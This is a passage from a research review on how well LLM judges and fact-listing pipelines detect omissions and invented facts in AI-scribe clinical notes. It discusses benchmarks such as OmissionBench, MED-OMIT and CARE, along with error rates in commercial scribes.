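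LLM judges can also be lenient about plain factual errors. *MLCR v1.1*, from the company Wisedocs, describes a judge for answers based on long medical records. Some models, including Claude Opus 4.8, often passed an answer because it was roughly right overall, even when individual claims were wrong. Wisedocs added an instruction telling the judge to check each date, attribution and conclusion against the source before passing the answer.

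A checker can put inferences in their own category instead of labeling each one supported or hallucinated. BN and colleagues used such a category when they had scribes label natural errors. A checker for visit notes could accept "lisinopril" for "Zestril" without comment but prompt the doctor to confirm "Peptic ulcer disease" before signing.

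## A controlled test of whether LLM judges notice omissions

An LLM judge can agree with clinicians simply because it misses the same omissions. Fox and colleagues avoided this problem by planting the errors themselves. Their dataset, OmissionBench, released in August 2026, contains 500 pairs of notes, each with a complete note and a copy with one planted error. The researchers sell evaluation tools, and one of the judges they tested runs in their product. They published their prompts and the judges' raw answers, so others can check the results.

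### Errors in clinicians' reference notes

A clinician's reference note is the obvious answer key. Two public collections include such notes. PriMock57 has recordings of UK primary-care consultations with actors as patients, and ACI-Bench, which BN and colleagues also used, has simulated US consultations.

Before relying on these notes, Fox and colleagues had an LLM compare 98 of them with their transcripts, with instructions to accept valid paraphrases. All 98 had at least one material discrepancy, meaning one that could change how a reader understands or manages the patient. The average was 10.7 per note in PriMock57 and 7.1 in ACI-Bench. Including minor ones, the LLM found:

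| Discrepancy | PriMock57 (53 notes) | ACI-Bench (45 notes) |
|---|---|---|
| Fact missing from the note | 574 | 356 |
| Fact recorded wrongly | 195 | 98 |
| Statement without support in the transcript | 154 | 193 |
| Suspicion turned into a certainty | 107 | 56 |

The figure of 98 out of 98 depends on a strict LLM auditor, though. The clinicians in PriMock57 deliberately wrote short case summaries, so many of the "missing" facts were probably not mistakes. Fox, a physician, checked eight of the later corrections and judged that each fixed a real defect, but eight is a small sample.

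### Building an answer key from the transcript

Fox and colleagues therefore built their answer key from the transcripts. They used the two public collections and 40 consultations they had written themselves. For each consultation, Claude Opus 5 read the transcript without seeing any note and listed the facts a complete note should contain. Each entry had to state a single fact and quote the words that supported it. Further LLM calls checked that the transcript supported the facts, that they mattered clinically, and that none came from outside the transcript. The researchers dropped any list that still had serious problems after one revision.

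Real recordings caused the most problems. With the first version of the instructions, 19 of the 57 PriMock57 sheets failed, partly because the model stated garbled speech as definite fact. After several corrections, four failed.

The researchers could test this step on 30 of their own consultations, because they had written a fact list for each one. In the 27 whose new sheets passed the checks, the model recovered 646 of the 650 listed facts. It listed 42 facts per consultation, compared with 24 in the human-written lists. A second pass kept only facts whose absence would make a competent clinician consider the note deficient, which reduced the averages to between 25 and 33.

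That standard is still demanding. A judge might pass a note that lacks one of these facts because it didn't detect the omission, or because it didn't classify the fact as required.

An LLM then corrected each clinician's reference note until it agreed with the fact sheet, changing as little as possible. These corrected notes became the complete notes in the pairs, although 17 of the 98 still failed the strictest check.

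### What remains of a deleted fact

Deleting one fact from a clinical note was difficult because about a third of the facts in the complete notes appeared in more than one place. Fox and colleagues made 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, and 55 failed verification. The most common reasons were that some trace remained or that the note no longer read naturally.

They therefore created three levels of omission. Suppose the complete note for the invented cough consultation lists a childhood rash from penicillin under "Allergies" and repeats the allergy under "Plan" as the reason for choosing doxycycline.

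| Level | What the edited note might still contain | Pairs in the main test |
|---|---|---|
| Complete removal | Nothing about the allergy | 150 |
| Fragment | A childhood rash, with no mention of penicillin | 86 |
| Restatement | No entry under "Allergies", but the allergy is still given under "Plan" | 57 |

The restatement level loses the least information, and some clinicians might not call it an omission. But in 55 of the 61 restatement pairs, the remaining mention was under a different heading, so a doctor who looked only in the expected place would miss it.

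Two LLMs also graded how much each fact mattered, using a written rubric. They rated 151 of the 293 omissions in the main test as critical, meaning the error could change the patient's care or create a safety risk. The other 202 pairs contain an added or altered fact, bringing the test to 495 pairs from 112 consultations. The researchers left out five pairs because a prompt-writing program had already been given those consultations.

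### Results for eight judges

The judge was GPT-5.4, which is older than the strongest models of December 2026. It had to answer without reasoning first, a setting that Fox and colleagues chose to match the cost and speed limits of real products. They tested eight designs, covering every combination of three choices:

- The judge checks only whether the transcript supports the note, or also whether anything important is missing.
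- It answers yes or no, or gives a score from 0 to 10.
- It answers once, or eight times with the answers combined.

Each design judged every note in three separate runs. The last three columns below cover omissions only.

| Judge checks | Answer | Paired discrimination, added or altered facts | Paired discrimination, omissions | AUC | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
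| Support | Yes/no, once | 0.875 | 0.500 | 0.503 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support | Yes/no, eight times | 0.904 | 0.509 | 0.512 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support | Score, once | 0.911 | 0.549 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support | Score, eight times | 0.944 | 0.582 | 0.549 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no, once | 0.792 | 0.539 | 0.542 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no, eight times | 0.869 | 0.591 | 0.562 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
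| Support and completeness | Score, once | 0.895 | 0.585 | 0.573 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Support and completeness | Score, eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 | 0.575 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Every design was good at telling a note with an added or altered fact from the matching note without that change, scoring 0.79 to 0.94. On omissions, the same designs scored 0.50 to 0.63, where guessing would score 0.5.

The contrast looks starker than it is in the first four rows because those judges weren't asked to look for omissions. The last four rows are a fairer test because the prompts asked whether anything important was missing, and those judges still scored only 0.539 to 0.634.

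The best design, in the last row, scored 0.690 on complete removals, 0.607 on fragments and 0.526 on restatements. Leaving out the restatements would raise its overall score only from 0.63 to about 0.66, so these debatable cases don't explain the poor result. The design did somewhat better on critical omissions (0.683) than on peripheral ones (0.568).

The results were worse on single notes, without a twin for comparison. The two yes/no designs that checked completeness flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the complete notes. If 100 of 1,000 notes had an omission, the better of these two designs would flag about 42 of them and 289 of the complete notes, for a precision of 13%, compared with 10% for picking notes at random. When the researchers combined the three runs for each note, the gap between the detection and false-alarm rates was no longer clearly distinguishable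 from chance.

More elaborate judges had the same weakness. G-Eval, which scores several qualities of a note separately, reached 0.890 on added or altered facts and 0.568 on omissions. A prompt that the researchers wrote to find omissions, with eight worked examples, reached 0.754 on added or altered facts and 0.639 on omissions.

### Moving the threshold

Some changes to a judge make it flag more flawed notes without making it any better at telling them from sound ones. Suppose that flawed and sound notes have the same distribution of scores, with 20% scoring 7 or below and 50% scoring 8 or below. If a developer raises the flagging threshold from 7 to 8, the detection rate rises from 20% to 50%, but so does the false-alarm rate, and the AUC stays at 0.5.

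Most of the fixes that Fox and colleagues tried mainly raised or lowered the detection and false-alarm rates together. Adding completeness to the instructions of the simplest yes/no judge raised its detection rate from 9.6% to 40.3% and its false-alarm rate from 8.9% to 31.8%. Asking for a score instead of a yes/no answer lowered both rates. Each change improved paired discrimination by about 0.05 on average, a slight gain that was not enough to make the judges useful on single notes.

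Combining eight scores per note from the completeness judge, instead of using one, mostly broke ties. With one score, the judge rated the flawed note lower in 27% of the omission pairs, tied on 63% and got the order wrong in 10%. With eight, it was right in 43%, tied on 41% and wrong in 16%. Reporting only the correct pairs would show a gain of 16 percentage points, but paired discrimination, which counts ties as half correct, rose only from 0.585 to 0.634.

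The wording test used the judge from the researchers' own product. Its prompt included an instruction that omissions were not errors. Deleting that instruction didn't help, as the detection rate went from 16.4% to 13.1%. Adding an instruction to report clinically significant omissions raised it to 25.6%, while the false-alarm rate stayed at 12.1%. No other wording change caught more omissions without raising false alarms. The judge still missed about three-quarters of the flawed notes, and its false-alarm rate remained above the researchers' 10% limit.

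### Letting a program rewrite the prompt

The researchers also tried GEPA, a program that improves prompts. It runs a prompt on example notes, then a second LLM rewrites the prompt based on a description of the mistakes. GEPA keeps the new prompt if it scores better.

A prompt chosen for its results on one set of examples can work poorly on others. In the first attempt, the chosen prompt wrongly flagged only 2 of the 22 complete notes used to develop it, a false-alarm rate of 9%. On new notes, its false-alarm rate was 22%, about the same as its detection rate of 23%.

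For a stricter test, Fox and colleagues used 45 consultations to find mistakes, 20 to choose the best prompt, and 47 that GEPA never saw. They split the data by consultation because pairs from the same consultation share a transcript and a complete note. The results for the whole-note judge were:

| | Original prompt | GEPA's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Paired discrimination, 20 consultations used to choose | 0.615 | 0.688 |
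| Detection rate, same 20 | 2.1% | 25.0% |
| Paired discrimination, 47 unseen consultations | 0.622 | 0.626 |
| Detection rate, same 47 | 13.0% | 8.4% |

The judge answered once per note in the first two rows and eight times per note in the last two, so only figures in the same row can be compared fairly. Within each set, both prompts had the same false-alarm rate.

The improvement disappeared on the unseen notes. However, the 95% interval for the change in paired discrimination runs from −0.126 to +0.133, so a moderate gain is still possible. The judge also had no room to reason during the search, so a prompt that required several steps could fail because the judge couldn't carry them out.

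### Gemini and a larger reasoning budget

Fox and colleagues repeated two of the eight designs with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is also older than the strongest models of December 2026. Both designs still scored lower on omissions than on added or altered facts. The simplest design scored 0.551 on omissions and 0.951 on added or altered facts, and the completeness design with a single score got 0.683 and 0.961.

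On single notes, though, the completeness design did much better than it had with GPT-5.4. It flagged 19.9% of the notes with an omission and 2.1% of the complete ones. That meets the researchers' definition of usable detection, although it still misses about four in five notes with an omission.

Flagging every note that Gemini scored below 10 raised detection to 44.9% and falsely flagged 9.6% of complete notes. If 100 of 1,000 notes had an omission, about a third of the flags would be correct, compared with 13% for the GPT-5.4 design above. The researchers found this threshold after seeing the scores, and it works only because Gemini gave most complete notes a perfect 10. Still, the result means that the conclusion that a judge reading the whole note is almost useless for finding omissions applies to GPT-5.4 at these settings, not to LLM judges in general.

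The difference in results may be partly due to the reasoning settings. Gemini 3.1 Pro doesn't allow users to turn reasoning off, so it ran at the lowest setting, while GPT-5.4 ran with reasoning off.

Reasoning helps GPT-5.4. On the 131 omission pairs from the 47 unseen consultations, a high reasoning setting raised the single-score completeness judge's result from 0.570 to 0.670. The result for the hand-written omission prompt barely changed, from 0.635 to 0.649. The judges also got better at spotting added and altered facts, so more reasoning didn't close the gap between those errors and omissions. On restatements, the judges stayed close to guessing.

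### A check against errors that physicians labelled

An LLM planted all the added and altered facts in OmissionBench, and such errors may be unusually easy to spot. To check this, Fox and colleagues ran their best GPT-5.4 design on 300 texts from MEDEC, a collection of clinical texts whose errors physicians labelled. Each text contains at most one error, and each flawed text comes with a corrected version.

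Paired discrimination was 0.827, compared with 0.939 on the planted errors, so the planted errors seem easier to detect. The AUC was 0.811, still far above the 0.575 that the same design reached on omissions. At a 10% false-alarm rate, the judge caught 51.3% of the flawed texts.

MEDEC provides no source text, such as a transcript, to check a note against, so the judge had to recognise from medical knowledge that something was wrong. All the errors replace correct content with incorrect content, so MEDEC can't show how well a judge finds omissions.

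MEDEC was useful for another test of the threshold problem because it has no omissions. The researchers compared two prompts, one of which also asked the judge to check that the text was complete. This extra instruction raised the detection rate from 87.8% to 96.8% and the false-alarm rate from 52.8% to 72.9%, even though there were no omissions for the judge to find. The AUC was about 0.8 with either prompt.

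### Why a missing fact may be harder to find

One proposed explanation comes from *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025), the general test in which models compare an original document with a shortened copy. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and proposed changes to computer code. According to Fox and colleagues, the 2025 models were good at finding inserted text, with F1 scores of 86% to 99.5%, but scored 57% lower on average at finding deletions.

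LLMs process text with a mechanism called attention. The model gives each piece of text a list of numbers, called a key. For each piece, it computes how relevant the others are by comparing the piece with their keys, then draws most of its information from the best matches. A deleted sentence has no key, and Fu and colleagues suggest that this is why models have trouble attending to gaps. When the researchers put a visible marker where each deleted piece had been, the models recovered much of the lost performance.

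A clinical checker can't use such markers, because whoever inserted them would already need to know what was missing. The explanation is also incomplete, because the missing fact does have keys in the transcript, so a judge could start there and look for the fact in the note. Fox and colleagues think judges fail because an open question such as "is anything missing?" gives them no particular fact to look for. In support of this, they got better results by first listing the transcript's facts and then checking each one.

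### Incomplete answers from medical chatbots

In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University (2026) tested whether LLM judges could tell when a chatbot's answer to a patient left out something important. The task was different, but they found a similar weakness. The judges were Llama 3.3 70B, OpenBioLLM-70B and GPT-5 Mini, all far weaker than the best models of December 2026.

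One dataset, MedExpert, has 540 answers to questions about pregnancy and young adults' mental health, in which clinicians marked omissions and how much harm each could do. The other has 1,281 conversations from HealthBench, which Farrow and colleagues also used. The judges applied three kinds of rubric: a three-point scale, a five-point scale based on potential harm, and a checklist for each question. DeLucia and colleagues excluded the checklist results for HealthBench because the judges had used the same criteria that determined the correct answers.

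The AUC was 0.49 to 0.56 on MedExpert and 0.50 to 0.66 on HealthBench. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, a judge would have to flag about 90% of the complete ones too. Clinicians would still have to read at least nine answers in ten, so the judge would save them almost no work.

Giving the judge scored examples and instructions to search for missing information mostly moved its threshold for flagging an answer as incomplete. On HealthBench, Llama's detection rate with the five-point scale rose from 27% to 68%, while its AUC went from 0.65 to 0.64. On the three-point scale, however, Llama's AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.63. Without examples, Llama had rated nearly every answer as complete on this scale, and so many tied scores keep the AUC close to 0.5 regardless of whether the model detected any omissions.

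The judge could correctly call an answer incomplete without finding the omission that concerned the clinician. When both called an answer incomplete, they named the same main problem in only 24.6% of cases and entirely different problems in 30.2%. In one example about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician wanted a warning about dropping a weight on the abdomen. The judge instead flagged missing advice on when to stop exercising and on conditions such as pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure. A developer who used the judge's criticism to revise the chatbot's answer would leave the clinician's concern unaddressed.

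GPT-5 Mini judged whether the reasons matched, so these percentages depend on one of the models under test. The correct answers for HealthBench also depend partly on an LLM, because GPT-4.1 judged which of the clinicians' criteria each response met.

The chatbot study doesn't confirm the gap in OmissionBench either, because it had no comparison with added or altered facts. The judges also had no transcript showing what the answer should include, so they had to work that out from medical knowledge, and clinicians may disagree about it too.

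### Planted omissions and real notes

The biggest uncertainty about OmissionBench is whether clinicians would agree that its omissions are errors. LLMs wrote the fact sheets, removed the facts and checked the results. Fox reviewed small samples of this work but had also designed the study. An outside clinician tested only the rubric for grading severity, on findings from a related study. Fox and colleagues say that any future work should put independent checks of the omissions first.

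All the pairs with added or altered facts come from an earlier version of the dataset, while 185 of the omission pairs were newly built. This difference probably doesn't explain the gap, because the best GPT-5.4 design scored 0.610 on those 185 pairs, only slightly below its 0.634 on all omission pairs.

Planted omissions are also simpler than real ones, because each edited note has exactly one. The researchers ran the same judge design on 261 notes from commercial AI scribes. The judge flagged 29.9% of the 87 notes in which a panel of LLMs had verified an omission, and 9.8% of the 174 in which the panel had verified no errors. These rates are much further apart than the 8.3% and 6.5% on OmissionBench and would meet the researchers' definition of usable, but the judge may have flagged many of the 87 notes for an invented or altered fact without noticing the omission. Those notes contained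 284 verified errors of all kinds, more than three per note.

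## Listing the source's facts and checking each one

A checker can list the facts in the transcript and look for each one in the note. This replaces the open question "Is anything missing from this note?" with many easier ones, such as "Does the note mention the childhood rash from penicillin?" If the answer is no, the clinician knows which fact to look for.

### MED-OMIT and the weight of a fact

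*MED-OMIT*, by Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues at the company Curai Health (2023), used this approach to measure omissions in summaries of a patient's history. GPT-4 listed the facts in a consultation, then marked each one as present in the summary or omitted. The standard was strict, so if the patient had "severe pain" and the summary included only "pain", the fact counted as omitted.

A good summary leaves out a lot, so MED-OMIT also weights each omission. GPT-4 lists up to ten possible diagnoses and grades every fact by how much it matters to them. In one example, a 49-year-old woman with heart failure complains of tiredness and dizziness:

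| Fact missing from the summary | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Her haemoglobin is low | 1 |
| Her heart function is slightly reduced | 0.5 |
| She went to Vermont to explore the mountains | 0.1 |
| She ate two cheeseburgers on the trip | 0.1 |
| She has no shortness of breath or trouble lying flat | 0.1 |

The penalties add up to 1.8, and more than half of that comes from the haemoglobin, which could explain the tiredness. The trip would matter more if the doctor suspected Lyme disease. The last grade looks too low. Breathlessness when lying flat is a classic sign of worsening heart failure, so a doctor would want to know that she doesn't have it.

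A fact can also get a high penalty if it is the only one that points to a particular bodily process. GPT-4 groups facts by the process they point to, and each fact in a group of size S gets a penalty of 1/S. Pain and swelling at the same joint both suggest inflammation, so each gets 0.5, while a fact alone in its group gets 1. MED-OMIT uses whichever penalty is higher, so a fact that points to an unlikely but possible disease can still get a high penalty.

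Three doctors reviewed 330 of GPT-4's decisions. They agreed with it in 80% of cases on whether a fact was missing and in 89% on how important the fact was. The second figure may be too high, because the doctors saw GPT-4's importance grade and only had to change it if they disagreed.

Schumacher and colleagues used the total penalty to compare summarising models. That total doesn't show whether a particular note needs to be checked again, which a clinic has to decide.

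### A pipeline that lists facts before seeing the note

Fox and colleagues built a pipeline that makes this decision, and tested it on the same benchmark that had defeated most of their whole-note judges. It has four steps:

1. Claude Opus 5 reads the transcript and lists the clinically important facts, about 39 per consultation.
2. A second model removes unsupported and duplicate facts, and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral. About 38 remain.
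3. GPT-5.4 reads the note and decides whether each fact is fully present, partly present or absent.
4. A model looks again for each absent fact. It can overturn the verdict only by quoting the words in the note that state the fact, and a program checks that the quote is real.

The first two steps use only the transcript. If the model could see the note while listing facts, it might list the ones the note contains. The program therefore stops if it finds any of the note's text in the prompts for these steps. GPT-5.4 doesn't see the severity grades either, because they might make it search harder for some facts than for others.

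The pipeline flags a note if any critical fact is missing. It flagged 24.6% of the 293 notes with an omission and 2.7% of the 112 complete notes. The best whole-note design with GPT-5.4 and reasoning turned off flagged 8.3% and 6.5%, respectively. Each flag includes the missing fact, its severity and a quote from the transcript.

The method costs $0.45 a note, and the second step accounts for 71% of that. A simpler version, which lists the facts and checks only whether each is present, costs $0.094 a note. But it doesn't grade severity, so it can't apply the rule about critical facts.

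### One missing fact among 38

The usual way to combine the verdicts is a coverage score, the share of listed facts that the note contains. As with concept F1, one serious omission barely changes the score. A note that lacks one of 38 facts still scores 97.4%, even if the missing fact is a penicillin allergy.

Fox and colleagues gave critical facts four times the weight of peripheral ones, but this didn't solve the problem. Complete notes had an average coverage of 0.953, and notes with an omission had 0.929. The next table shows what happened when the researchers used the same verdicts in different ways on 47 consultations that they had kept out of the prompt search:

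| When the pipeline flags a note | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage is below a strict threshold | 7.6% | 2.1% |
| Coverage is below the best threshold with at most 10% false alarms | 18.3% | 8.5% |
| Any critical fact is absent | 20.6% | 2.1% |

At the same false-alarm rate, the rule catches 2.7 times as many flawed notes as the average does.

The researchers thought of the rule after seeing these verdicts, which could have made it look better than it is. However, it did slightly better on the 162 omission pairs they had not used to choose it, catching 27.8%. Extending the rule to supporting facts raised the detection rate on the full benchmark to 59.0%, but it also raised the false-alarm rate to 35.7%, because good notes often leave such facts out.

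The pipeline's grades may be too severe. Fox, the physician who led the study, re-graded ten facts that had triggered a flag. Fox called only one critical without seeing the pipeline's grades, and six after reviewing the context. Fox considered all ten clinically important, but a clinician who sees "critical" too often may stop taking it seriously.

### The same procedure in one prompt

The second method uses the prompt from the researchers' first attempt with GEPA, which had flagged complete new notes almost as often as flawed ones. The prompt tells the judge to list the important facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one. In that first attempt, the judge ran with reasoning turned off, so it had no space to work through these steps.

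Fox and colleagues reran the same prompt with GPT-5.4 at a high reasoning setting. The model now gave more than 90% of the complete notes a perfect 10, which made it possible to flag any note that scored below 10. In this table, the single prompt's detection and false-alarm rates combine three runs by majority vote, while the pipeline's rates come from one run.

| | Pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
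| Detection rate | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Detection rate for critical omissions | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| False-alarm rate | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| Correct and wrong flags per 1,000 notes, if 100 have an omission | 25 and 24 | 37 and 56 |
| What the flag contains | The missing fact, its severity and a quote | A score below 10 |

The single prompt catches more omissions at about a tenth of the price, but a clinician may have to compare each flagged note in full with the transcript. The prompt does ask the model to list what is missing, but the flagging rule uses only the score.

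The price appears to cover one call, but the majority vote needs three. A single run caught 38.6% to 41.0% of the flawed notes and flagged 6.2% to 9.8% of the complete ones. The pipeline's price drops to $0.14 a note if several notes about the same consultation share one fact list.

Changing the single prompt's threshold doesn't make it perform like the other method. Most of the flawed notes it catches score exactly 9, so flagging only scores of 8 or below cuts its detection rate to 14.3%, with a 0.9% false alarm rate. The two methods also catch partly different sets of flawed notes, but the researchers haven't tested them combined.

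With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, the single prompt gave similar results on the unseen consultations, at 34.4% detection and 6.4% false alarms. The pipeline had a smaller advantage with Gemini, catching 22.1% of the flawed notes, compared with 16.5% for an ordinary whole-note judge at the same 2.1% false-alarm rate.

### The list, the verdicts and the extra reasoning

The pipeline changes several things at once, so Fox and colleagues also added some of its parts to an ordinary GPT-5.4 judge. All scores below come from the same 131 omission pairs.

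| Judge | Paired discrimination on omissions |
|---|---|
| Reads the note and gives one score | 0.570 |
| Same, with the pipeline's fact list in the prompt | 0.634 |
| Same, with a high reasoning setting but no list | 0.670 |
| Same, with both the list and the reasoning | 0.699 |
| Simpler pipeline, with a verdict on each fact and no extra reasoning | 0.786 |

The list closes about 30% of the gap between the ordinary judge and the pipeline, and reasoning closes nearly half. Together they close 60%. The pipeline does better, even without extra reasoning, because it has to answer for every fact. The judge with the list could still give one overall impression, and it used only four different scores for 198 notes.

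The share due to the list is a rough estimate because it relies on a result from one run, and the ordinary judge's score varied from 0.508 to 0.603 over three runs.

The result could also be circular, because the model that lists facts for the pipeline also built the benchmark's answer key and may simply be good at listing the facts the benchmark counts. To test this, the researchers listed the facts with a cruder method that used different prompts and a different model. Its coverage score reached 0.801 on the same pairs, so the result doesn't depend on that one model. But the cruder method was useless as a finished checker, because it listed about 62 facts per consultation, more than any sensible note contains, and flagged 98.7% of the complete notes.

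In another check, a physician reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best whole-note judge had disagreed. The physician did not know which verdict came from which system, and agreed with the pipeline on all ten. One note was missing an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin, and another was missing a positive Murphy's sign, a pain response that suggests an inflamed gallbladder. One of the ten was a supposedly complete note that the pipeline had flagged, so at least one of its false alarms may have been a real omission.

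The physician was again Fox, who had designed the pipeline. The ten notes also say nothing about omissions that both judges missed.

### Invented facts and facts in the wrong place

A checker that only looks for the transcript's facts will mostly miss anything else in the note. In the invented cough consultation, adding "Heart sounds normal" changes none of the verdicts, because the transcript's facts are all still in the note. The doubled ramipril dose is easier to catch because "Ramipril 5 mg" is on the list, and a careful checker should mark it as absent.

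The pipeline's coverage score had a paired discrimination of 0.661 on added and altered facts, compared with 0.79 to 0.94 for the whole-note judges. Fox and colleagues therefore recommend a separate judge to check the note's statements against the transcript. The single prompt, which instructs the judge to compare the two texts in both directions, doesn't have this weakness and scored 0.978.

Both methods fail on restatements, where the fact is missing from its main place in the note but still appears elsewhere. The pipeline flagged none of these 57 notes. The single prompt flagged four, or 7.0%, about the same as its false-alarm rate.

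The instructions help explain why a judge would pass these notes. Under the simpler pipeline's prompt, a fact counts as present even if it is in an unexpected section. The single prompt includes an instruction not to penalise a note for recording a fact only once. Fox and colleagues suggest checking coverage section by section, but they haven't tested it.

### Thresholds on real scribe notes

The benchmark's complete notes are unusually complete, because an LLM had corrected them until they matched a list of facts. Fox and colleagues also ran both methods on the same 261 commercial scribe notes as the whole-note judge, of which a panel of LLMs had cleared 174:

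| Method | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline, original rule | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single prompt, original threshold | 85.1% | 44.2% |
| Single prompt, new threshold | 32.2% | 5.2% |
| Whole-note judge, original threshold | 29.9% | 9.8% |

At its original threshold, the single prompt raised 74 correct flags and 77 false alarms. Real notes leave out more than the benchmark notes do, and only 56% of the notes the panel had cleared scored a perfect 10.

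After the researchers set a new threshold, the prompt caught 28 of the 87 flawed notes, while the whole-note judge caught 26. The prompt's remaining advantage was mostly that it raised fewer false alarms, 9 compared with 17. The researchers didn't recalibrate the pipeline, so nobody knows whether it can reach a usable false-alarm rate on real notes. The pipeline did name the omission the panel had verified in 34 of the 45 flawed notes it caught, although a program judged this by matching words.

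Some of the false alarms are probably real omissions. The share of scribe notes with something worth reporting ranged from 27.8% to 96.5%, depending on how strict the standard was.

### CARE: separate flags for the two kinds of error

A clinic that wants to use such a checker has to set the threshold using its own notes. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this that puts a statistical limit on how much the checker misses.

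CARE works with sentences instead of atomic facts. GPT-5-mini rates how well the source supports each sentence in the summary. It also rates each source sentence for importance and for how well the summary covers it. CARE averages five runs of each rating. It then puts a red flag on summary sentences with low support and a blue flag on source sentences that seem important but missing from the summary.

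In one example, a man with heart failure sees his doctor after a visit to the emergency room. CARE flagged 6 of the summary's 33 sentences, two of which were unsupported, and 6 of the conversation's 38 turns, two of which were omissions. The reviewer would read 12 short passages to find four errors. One omitted fact was that he had no vision problems after a cataract operation, which has little bearing on his heart failure.

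### How the guarantee works

To set the red-flag threshold, a hospital needs a sample of summaries with every hallucination labelled. Suppose there are n of them, and that at some threshold m of them would contain at least one unflagged hallucination. CARE chooses the threshold with the fewest flags that still satisfies

(m + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the risk the hospital will accept. Bedi and colleagues used 15% in their main tests. With 99 labelled summaries, m can be at most 14.

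The extra 1 is the next summary, which the formula counts as a failure as a precaution. If that summary comes from the same population as the others, it is equally likely to be any one of the 100, and at most 15 of those are failures, so its chance of containing an unflagged hallucination is at most 15%. Statisticians call this method **conformal risk control**. It works even with a bad judge, though such a judge has to flag more sentences to meet the target. The small model Qwen3.5-4B met it by flagging every sentence.

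The blue flags need two thresholds, one for importance and one for coverage. They also have a different target, which allows at most 15% of a document's omissions to go unflagged, averaged over all documents. CARE tries pairs of thresholds in a fixed order, starting with the pair that flags every sentence. It stops when it can't show with 95% confidence that a pair meets the target. It then picks the pair with the fewest flags from those that passed.

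This test needs at least 19 labelled documents, because even a pair of thresholds that misses nothing in n documents has an error probability of 0.85ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 19. With fewer documents, CARE shows the reviewer the entire source.

CARE also benefits from testing the two thresholds together. When the researchers instead set the importance threshold first and then added a coverage threshold without testing it, 19% to 50% of omissions went unflagged.

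One of the guarantee's two assumptions is that new documents resemble the labelled ones, so a hospital has to recalibrate if its notes or its summarising model change. When the researchers calibrated on shorter hospital records and tested on longer ones, 17.5% of summaries had an unflagged hallucination, above the 15% limit.

The labels must also be correct, and in this study GPT-5 produced them. Two clinicians independently labelled 46 of the documents. CARE had flagged the sentence in 73 of the 83 cases where one of them marked a hallucination. On visit notes, it missed 6.7% of omissions according to one clinician's labels and 21.0% according to the other's, and the formula can't resolve their disagreement about what the notes should have included.

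Finally, the 15% is an average, so it may not hold for an individual patient or for a group of patients whose records are unusually hard to summarise.

### What reviewers have to read

Bedi and colleagues tested CARE on summaries by Llama 3.3 70B. That model and both GPT-5 models are older than the strongest models of December 2026. These are the results for the four clinical datasets, averaged over 100 random splits into calibration and test documents:

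| Summary | Has an unflagged hallucination | Summary sentences flagged | Average share of omissions unflagged | Source sentences flagged | Has an unflagged omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit note from a consultation | 12.2% | 13.7% | 5.7% | 29.3% | 11.9% |
| Conclusion of a chest X-ray report | 5.7% | 24.4% | 2.0% | 26.4% | 2.6% |
| Account of a hospital stay | 12.5% | 13.5% | 10.4% | 62.0% | 63.0% |
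| Discharge summary from all the notes of a stay | 12.8% | 22.6% | 9.1% | 65.7% | 93.6% |

CARE met both targets in every dataset, but meeting them on long records takes a lot of reading. For a discharge summary, the reviewer gets 236 of the record's 359 sentences on average, and nearly every document still has an omission that CARE didn't flag. Scoring such a record costs about $0.87.

Three clinicians, all co-authors of the study, also did 75 reviews, about half of them with flags from an earlier version of CARE. They highlighted 60.3% of omissions with the flags and 50.4% without, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Counting every omission CARE displayed, even those the clinician ignored, raises the share with flags to 79.0%. Reviews took about 11 minutes either way.

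GPT-5 labeled only 17.7% of the omission flags as correct, and only 15.2% of the clinicians' own highlights. The clinicians also edited the summaries. In the 70 edited versions that GPT-5 assessed, the omission rate was about 12 percentage points lower than before editing, whether or not the clinician had seen the flags.

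## Errors in deployed AI scribes and the limits of clinician review

Clinics that use AI scribes rely mainly on the clinician who signs each note to catch errors. How well this works depends on how many errors the drafts contain and how many of them the clinician notices. *One note in three*, which Fox and colleagues released alongside OmissionBench in August 2026, examines how many errors the drafts contain. Other researchers have tested how many errors physicians notice, but only in small studies.

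### Counting errors in three commercial scribes

Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations, none with real patients, through three commercial products, which they call Scribes A, B and C. The consultations came from the same sources as those in OmissionBench: 57 from PriMock57, 45 from ACI-Bench and 40 that the researchers had written. Scribes B and C received audio, while Scribe A received the transcript and wrote two notes per consultation, using different templates. The three products wrote 565 notes in total.

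Claude Opus 5 then searched every note twelve times, eleven times for a particular kind of error, such as a wrong dose, and once for any other error. It flagged 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to review.

Two LLMs, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, read the full note and transcript for each of these candidates and tried to refute it. When they disagreed, GPT-5.4 decided. (All three models are older than the strongest models of December 2026.) Only 618 candidates, about one in ten, survived. Claude was reviewing its own proposals but rejected more of them than GPT-5.5 did (90.6% compared with 81.3%).

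The 618 findings include repeats because several searches could find the same error. One way of grouping them gives about 265 distinct errors. The researchers therefore base their headline figure on the number of notes with errors. Of the 565 notes, 177 (31.3%) had at least one verified error.

The scribes had no patient records, so they couldn't look up a name the microphone hadn't picked up. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the rate to 24.8%. The rate could still differ for a scribe connected to a patient record, which would supply some missing details but might also conflict with what the patient said. The researchers didn't test how the scribes would handle such conflicts.

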